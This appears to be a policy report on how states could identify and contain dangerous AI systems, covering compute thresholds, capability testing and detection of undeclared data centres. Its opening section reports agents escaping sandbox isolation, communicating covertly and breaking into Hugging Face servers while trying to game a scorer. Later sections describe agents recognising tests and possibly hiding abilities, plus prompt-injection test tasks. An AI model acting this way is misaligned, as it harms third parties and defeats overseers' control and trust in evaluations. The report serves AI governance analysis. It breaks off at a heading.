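# International cooperation to identify and contain dangerous AI systems

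## What it means to identify and contain a dangerous AI system

International cooperation to identify and contain dangerous AI systems means that states would work together to find AI systems that threaten people beyond one country's borders, and would prevent anyone from building, copying or running them. No treaty does this yet. The idea was proposed before the incidents that now motivate it. In October 2023, scientists from China, the United States, Britain and other countries met at Ditchley Park near Oxford and issued a joint statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They called for "red lines" that, if crossed, would require the operator to immediately shut down the system and all its copies, and they asked governments to work together to maintain the ability to do this.

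An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines training as the process that repeatedly adjusts these weights against examples until the model can recognise patterns and perform tasks. Training the largest models takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Developers get it from AI chips, which are specialised processors that they install by the thousand in data centres. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software, networks or other tools. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about a database, an agent can log in and change it.

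Somebody can copy a model's weights across a border over a network or on a drive. The original stays behind, so an inspector who checks it finds nothing missing. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, stays where it was built, and inspectors can weigh and count its fuel. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* in Biometric Update points out that nobody can recall weights once they have left a provider's control. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, gives up the possibility of recall on the day of release. A copy still does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable hardware, and data centres take up land and draw electricity.

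### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose agents they were or which model powered them. Five days later, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said the agents were its own.

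OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The tests ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model from affecting the outside world. According to OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, and no human directed the attack.

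METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best figures on scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

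Many agents had tasks that could not be solved, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI describes the search for answers online as a main driver of the incident, while METR concluded that the agents were mostly looking for information about how the automated scorer worked. They were trying to bypass a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain, so the operation gained them nothing.

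People at both companies saw parts of this at different times. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. OpenAI's responders trace it to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
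| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI takes the server offline and resumes testing on 7 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion of 11 to 13 July, attacker unknown. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its own data. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity in the same test. |
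| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirms that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

The victim, Hugging Face, found the intrusion before the developer, OpenAI, although OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says its incident response leaders did not understand that agents were communicating with one another. The two companies identified who was behind the attack by comparing stolen credentials, which they could do within a day because they were willing to talk to each other.

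Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July. It relied heavily on AI tools, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that nobody had commissioned METR to find the root cause.

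There were other such incidents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that AI models under evaluation had reached third parties' systems after a configuration error gave the models internet access. In September, the Australian government confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the government's Medicare statistics portal.

### Three objects of concern

A "dangerous system" can be a model in training, a finished model that someone may copy or misuse, or an agent already acting outside its limits. The July events involved all three, and identifying and containing a system mean something different in each case.

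A model in training has no users yet, and outsiders cannot examine it, but they may be able to observe the data centre, the chips and the power supply. Identifying such a model means learning that a large training run is under way, who is conducting it and what abilities it is likely to produce. Containing it means halting the run, delaying it or attaching conditions. Problems can begin at this stage. OpenAI found that, weeks before the attack, unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. On 25 July the company stopped all training of that model and its derivatives. Only a few OpenAI staff had ever used the model, so a foreign government that waited for a public release would have had nothing to examine.

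Identifying a dangerous model after it is finished means testing what it can do and establishing who holds copies. Containing it means guarding the weights and restricting who may use the model, and for what. This can be difficult even within a single company. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving a family of models and locked down the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version that was still running. An inspector from another country, with less access and less cooperative hosts, would face a much harder search.

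Restrictions on AI models can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from mounting one. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which it could do because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, the type that is hardest to contain.

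Responders must act quickly when an agent is at large. They have to detect it and trace it to an operator, which includes establishing whether a state meant it to act, a problem known as attribution. To contain it, they must end its processes, cancel its credentials and clean the machines it has reached. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 file repositories the agents had used for messages. These steps worked because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could switch them off. A developer could not switch off an agent running from copied weights on a stranger's hardware.

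For all three objects, states that promise restraint will want verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. Checking a promise not to train a certain kind of model requires knowing what happens inside data centres, and checking a promise to report escaped agents requires access to incident records.

### Why one government is not enough

A developer may build a system in one country, host it in another and sell it worldwide, and the rules differ in each. A government can command the companies on its own territory, but its orders are poorly suited to systems that cross borders. In June 2026, according to Biometric Update, the United States directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users, including Americans, for 18 days. Users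 abroad had no say.

Most governments are in a weaker position still, because they have no major developer to command. According to The Next Web (2026), the United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI warned in July that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on. The panel added that AI developers still run many of the safety assessments themselves.

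Another danger is that a government will mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Hugging Face accepted within days that OpenAI had meant no harm. Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI asked Channel 4 News what would happen if an American AI agent next hacked a Chinese website, or a Chinese agent hacked an American one, and each side had to convince the other that no official had ordered it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing said that the less two countries trust each other, the harder it is for either to tell a malfunction from an attack. US and Chinese officials have discussed a notification system for such cases, which neither government could create alone.

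### How great is the danger?

Most alarm about AI agents concerns loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Their report drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their definition because it excludes less serious incidents. Others use the term more loosely, and the broadest reading includes a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date".

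How one classifies the July incident depends on the definition. OpenAI began to shut its agents down soon after it understood what they were doing, so the incident did not meet the strict test. It comes much closer to meeting a test that asks only whether developers can no longer reliably predict and steer their system.

In February 2026, five months before the attack, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk remained uncertain. Newer models have since made the first claim harder to defend. The UN panel described the attack as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of how humans could lose control of AI. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

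Security specialists have been less alarmed. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a long-established monitoring service, argues in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. It recommends familiar remedies, such as isolating whatever executes code and keeping credentials short-lived. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Channel 4 News reports that many people in China regard American executives' talk of human extinction as self-serving and as a way to hold China back.

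Laboratory evidence on loss of control is inconclusive. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The two studies of autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself onto other machines, had conflicting results. This uncertainty matters for containment because an owner cannot simply switch off an agent that can replicate. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind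 the models involved in July.

The sceptics are right that ordinary security failures let the agents out, and the July record includes no system that its owner could not stop. But states have reason to cooperate even without a risk of extinction. Agents have already entered a foreign government's systems without anyone ordering them to, and a state whose systems are entered has to decide what the intrusion means before the developer has worked it out.

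Members of an adequate international regime would have to agree on which AI systems count as dangerous, perhaps using thresholds of compute or capability. They would have to find undeclared data centres, check what happens in declared ones, and keep dangerous models from spreading. When something went wrong, they would have to warn one another and stop any system that had already escaped control. An institution would have to run the regime, with benefits and penalties strong enough to persuade states to join and stay.

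## Agreeing on which systems count as dangerous

States that agree to restrict dangerous AI systems need a rule that two governments can apply separately and get the same answer. Existing proposals base this rule on either the compute used to train a model or the capabilities the model shows in tests. A government can apply a compute rule before training starts, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. Capability tests are closer to measuring what people fear, but they cannot be run until there is a model to test, and testers sometimes disagree about what the results show.

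### Limits on training compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform over the whole run. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most rely on a compute threshold, a level of training compute above which a duty or a ban applies. The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold, putting general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in a "systemic risk" category, and a former US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

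The definition of a dangerous system could rely on the number of weights in a model or the quality of its training data instead of compute, but these are harder to monitor or to measure objectively. The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would rather limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, write that a test for dangerous capabilities can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for.

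*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for policing AI hardware, four of which specify a limit. The four are Scher's, Al Ramiah's, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2023, revised 2025). All four aim to stop or pause the development of the most powerful systems, so the table shows the range of limits proposed by people who already favour a halt. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

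| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on a group of connected chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

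The 10^25 figure is the least firm. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of the ceilings in regulatory proposals. They focus more on how to revise a limit than on what the initial limit should be.

The compute thresholds in the strictest and loosest proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and Miotti has proposed both. His earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have banned systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulated them from 10^21. Nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model, as Scher and colleagues admit, so each threshold mostly reflects how much safety margin its proposers want.

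Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their ban at a level that existing models already exceed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the threshold. Many of these are open-weight models, so states could not stop people from using them. To try to keep anyone from improving them much, the draft separately limits further training of models that predate the agreement to 10^23 FLOP. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set a cap below what states already had, and it obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a description, which is why Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

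### What the limits mean in chips and days

Inspectors can see chips, buildings and electricity meters, so a limit in FLOP has to be converted into something physical. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Chips spend part of a real training run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that each one performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the rated speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one chip completes about 3.5 x 10^19 operations daily. At that rate, 10^24 operations take roughly 29,000 chip-days, which could mean 29,000 chips for one day, one chip for 29,000 days, or anything in between.

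| Training total | Chip-days | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 290 | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 50 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 million | 5,000 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

The table assumes that work divides evenly among the chips, which becomes harder as their number grows. It still shows why Scher and colleagues paired their ban with a limit of 16 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend, and someone using them secretly would need years to reach the prohibited total.

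The time needed to reach a computing threshold depends on the number format and chip speed assumed. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years rather than five, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and 50 per cent of the rated speed. Their draft treaty therefore specifies how to count operations in different formats. Miotti's 2023 draft counts 32-bit operations instead. Unless a treaty specifies how to count operations, two states could agree to "10^24 FLOP" and mean different amounts of training.

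*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would also cap the speed of a computing cluster. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 connected H100s at their rated speed. Such a cluster would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed cap would stop most developers long before the cap on total computation did. Aguirre's speed cap is ten times higher and would allow a run of that size in under ten months.

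A low limit on training compute is harder to enforce than a high one. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reliably reveal facilities with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a site of that size could break Scher's ban in three days. A less visible site with 1,000 chips could break it in a month. That smaller site would need most of a human lifetime to break a ban set at 10^27 FLOP, but a ban at that level would permit models trained with hundreds of times more compute than DeepSeek-V3. States would have to weigh a wide margin of safety against confidence that they can enforce the limit.

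### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Drawing on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP to train today would need 10^24 in a little over two years, and a ban fixed at 10^24 would then permit it. The same tenfold drop would take more than three years if the compute needed only halved each year, and about 17 months if it fell by a factor of five.

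Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about the average pace, because a regime can prepare for steady change but may get little warning of a sudden improvement.

To keep the same models out of reach, the parties would have to lower the limit by a factor of three each year. The permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would shrink with it, from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. If this continued, the limit would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also propose restricting research into better training methods, a step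 they call "controversial and normally a bad idea".

Other proposals would revise the compute threshold often. Miotti's 2023 draft has the parties meet at least once a year to review it. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving new models a broad set of tests and lowering the threshold whenever one matches an earlier model's performance with less compute. This is more practical than relying on tests to detect every danger, but it depends on developers revealing how much compute they used, and a developer with a valuable new method has a strong incentive not to reveal it.

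Developers now use compute after a model's initial training, both to train it further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems, and to let it work longer on each question when people use it. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether a threshold should count only the initial training or include the later stages. The broadest definition, in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, includes data preparation, fine-tuning, and the compute behind any training data written by another AI model. This would prevent developers from avoiding the limit by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, but it would also require records of everything that fed into a model, possibly going back years and across several companies.

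Limits on training don't restrict how many copies of a model someone runs, and part of the danger in July 2026 came from the large number of OpenAI's agents. Aguirre would cap the compute used to operate AI systems as well as to train them. Scher and colleagues would leave operation mostly unrestricted, because controlling it would require more invasive measures. They argue that this is a reason to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. The argument is weaker if such models already exist.

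### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold needs a list of dangerous abilities, a test for each and a score that triggers action. The lists overlap considerably. Those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed include cyberattack, deception, acquiring weapons and self-proliferation, in which a model spreads copies of itself. There is less agreement on the tests. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's score a lot, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

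It is also unclear what a high score should trigger. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard questions about biology is probably no use to someone building a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti recommends tests whose results would persuade a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with AI help could carry out the work. Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that a model is safe. An ambiguous result would then count against the developer, whereas under Righetti's approach it would not justify a pause.

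Governments have begun to test models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its members have published three joint exercises. AISI dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). That exercise examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu among them.

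The third exercise, whose results the network released in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. For the first strand, the institutes assembled 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent outright to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A last group tested whether the agent was careless, for example by asking it to publish a batch of posts, one of which included a password. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

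Two unnamed models served as agents. The larger one, whose weights are not public, passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks depending on the language, averaging 46 per cent. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23 per cent. Even the best results were lower than those for the worst category in the previous exercise, which tested only conversation. The models and topics differed, so this is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. A low score did not always mean dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed an innocent task if it refused to do it or, in some cases, if it could not use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks went wrong in execution.

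### Why testers disagree

The exercise was more informative about how to test agents, which was its main purpose. Human reviewers read each agent's reasoning and actions and marked the result as a pass or a fail. Two other AI models judged the same records. One disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The AI judges were usually more lenient. One task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classed it as harmless. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it because it had already started, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished.

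Human reviewers also disagreed with one another about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send a doctor a patient's data without removing the patient's name. Some forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked cases as impossible to assess. Translation introduced errors too, for instance when a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool the task relied on. Each combination of model and language was tested only once, and a difference of two percentage points equaled about three tasks.

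A treaty could remove some of this variation by prescribing the tasks, the settings and the scoring criteria. The network finished its first guidance document in 2026, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists comparability among its main subjects, including the settings in which a model produces answers and the criteria for scoring them. Disagreement over whether an act is harmful will be harder to remove, because it is partly about values. This disagreement would matter most near the threshold, where a few tasks could decide whether a company has to stop.

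Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. In the English tests, this happened at least twice with the larger model and five times with the smaller one. One agent, asked to invent a false identity and apply for a US social security number, did so and then advised that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues attribute much of this awareness to unrealistic tools, though this agent seems to have recognised the simulation from the task alone.

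If an agent misbehaves because it believes that nothing is at stake, the test exaggerates the danger. The opposite case is a greater problem for a treaty: a model recognises a test and behaves well, or hides an ability, until the test is over. The reassuring half of Righetti's argument, that a model which fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe, holds only if the model performed as well as it could. The July exercise did not measure how often models change their behaviour during tests, and a few incidents among 156 tasks are not enough to establish this. But a year later, OpenAI's agents looked for information about how an automated scorer worked, so testers can no longer assume that a system will ignore the test. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools and close reading of an agent's reasoning as well as its final answer.

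Even a reliable test would need testers whom every party trusts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in the three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, wrote new fraud tasks and tools for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues use it as their example of an institute that runs tests designed by others. Neither Kenya nor the AI Office could claim from this experience alone to have checked a model independently.

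The gap between the two leading AI powers is wider. China does not belong to the network, and the reports on the second and third exercises do not list the United States as a participant. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which a compute threshold triggers audits by a network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. The proposal sensibly uses compute to decide which models to examine and test results to decide what happens next. The existing network is a starting point for the technical work, but it has not yet shown that American and Chinese testers can examine the same model and accept each other's results.

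### Red lines

Some scientists and campaigners want red lines, which rule out certain systems or behaviour however much compute is involved. The scientists who met at Ditchley Park in 2023 called for them. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, backed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be developed safely, along with strong public support. The signatures do not commit any government, and the statement does not provide a test for either condition.

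Treaty drafts need more exact definitions, which have proved hard to write. Miotti's 2023 draft bans "human-level" AI, which it defines as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, but it doesn't list the tasks or set a passing score. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the ban covers models already on sale. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test for. Their draft avoids the need for such a test by legally presuming that anyone who trains a model beyond the compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would then only have to establish how much compute the developer used.

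A narrower criterion might be easier to test. Inspectors could place a model in an isolated network and see whether it copies itself to another machine, though studies of this ability have so far conflicted. A ban on AI systems breaking into other people's computers would be clearer still, and OpenAI's agents plainly did this in July. But inspectors could apply the ban only after a system had broken in, by which time a dangerous system would already be operating and would have to be stopped.

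## Finding data centres that have not been declared

Inspectors can enforce a limit on compute only on the computers they know about. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and a state that wanted to train a forbidden AI model could try the same. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that someone must monitor any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement. Inspectors must therefore keep monitored chips within the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

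According to one analysis, the search for undeclared chips will probably fail first as limits get stricter. Inspectors can monitor known chips equally well in small and large facilities, but small hidden facilities leave fewer traces. The analysis covers specialised AI chips, not the processors in ordinary computers. It also covers only what is technically possible, not what companies and governments would accept.

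### Satellite images

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat usually stands outside the building. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI buys its images of the sites from commercial suppliers, so it doesn't need permission from the owner or the host country.

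Analysts can also use cooling units to estimate roughly how many chips are inside. They work out how much heat each unit can remove from the number and size of its fans, then multiply by the number of units. They subtract a share for lighting and power supplies and divide the rest by the power that each chip and its server draw. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI reckons that four in five of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooler for another can cause a much larger error, and once led its analysts to estimate an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin.

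Outsiders have measured a Chinese site this way. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a data centre in Inner Mongolia, where land clearing began in October 2023. Analysts concluded that the first building was running in June 2025 because coloured smears in an image showed that its cooling fans were turning. In March 2026, water vapour above the towers suggested that it was still running, and in May parked cars helped to show that a second building had opened. By August they estimated the site at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. But nobody was hiding this site, since construction began with an official ceremony and a local government announced the completion of one building. Epoch AI also had to rely on a reported figure for how many of the racks were in use.

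Smaller sites are harder to recognise. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers look odd on a building that small, because in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings. The table compares Koopmanschap and Barten's facility sizes with the limits on connected chips in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal, converted at the H100's rated speed.

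| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Proposed limit at about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioners | *A Narrow Path* requires a licence |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Aguirre requires a licence |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | *A Narrow Path* bans anything larger |
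| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | The same equipment on a much larger scale | Aguirre bans anything larger |

The evidence for a detection cut-off at 10 MW is thin. It comes from a classifier Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The real cut-off could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, because the sample had no sites in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on this single analysis and say that intelligence agencies may do better. The perfect detection rate above 10 MW also doesn't show how many hospitals and factories the classifier would flag by mistake, and each false alarm could lead to an inspection.

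Finding a data centre in a large country is harder than recognising one in a photograph. Epoch AI usually starts with a lead, such as a company announcement or a social media post. It learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from The New York Times. Its analysts then searched one county, found freshly cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, so it probably needs more than 10 MW of power. An owner trying to hide a data centre would avoid both publicity and a familiar design.

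Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, but the percentage is older than the total. Epoch AI calculated it when its database covered 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the coverage at 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026. The latest estimate, for 3 December, is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

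The database's coverage has grown as researchers added sites, so much of the missing capacity may be in places they have not examined. The database mostly covers the United States and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Epoch AI also says the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

### Electricity and other physical traces

Inspectors could also search a utility's records for large customers with flat electricity demand. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, whereas demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls. Inspectors would need the utility's cooperation, though, and a government hiding a data centre could block it.

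A utility can easily notice a steady load of 10 MW, but the load alone doesn't show whether the customer is a data centre. Smelters and paper mills also run continuously, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. A data centre drawing 0.1 MW could be mistaken for any of millions of American businesses.

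An owner can also avoid the grid by using a private power supply. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, and note that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much. A private supply will look less suspicious if more companies build power plants for their own data centres. For sites that use the grid, power lines are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters, which use as much power as a large data centre, and they doubt that any large data centre now gets its power through buried lines.

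Checking electricity use and satellite images together helps, because a building that looks like a warehouse may still use far too much power for one. Other physical methods have narrower uses:

- Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles, but a state can close its airspace.
- Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even underground. They have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but cannot search a country, and an owner can dampen the vibration.
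- Intercepted network traffic reveals little, because the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the building. An owner can remove what remains by disconnecting the cluster from outside networks.

### People and suppliers

Spies, whistleblowers and careless employees can reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible and think a regime could be using them within a year. Whistleblowers can act without the state's consent, but international officials need it to interview the state's engineers. Small sites are the hardest to find, because fewer people work there and fewer outsiders know about them.

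*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, so the companies that sell them may also have records of an undeclared site. These records are most useful when the suppliers are outside the suspected country and their own governments can require them to cooperate.

Most of these methods can only raise a suspicion. Confirming or dismissing it would usually require a challenge inspection, in which inspectors enter a suspected site at short notice, whether or not the state has declared it. Baker and colleagues expect such inspections to work poorly against well-hidden sites whose operators keep strict secrecy, since inspectors must first know where to go.

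### Records of who bought the chips

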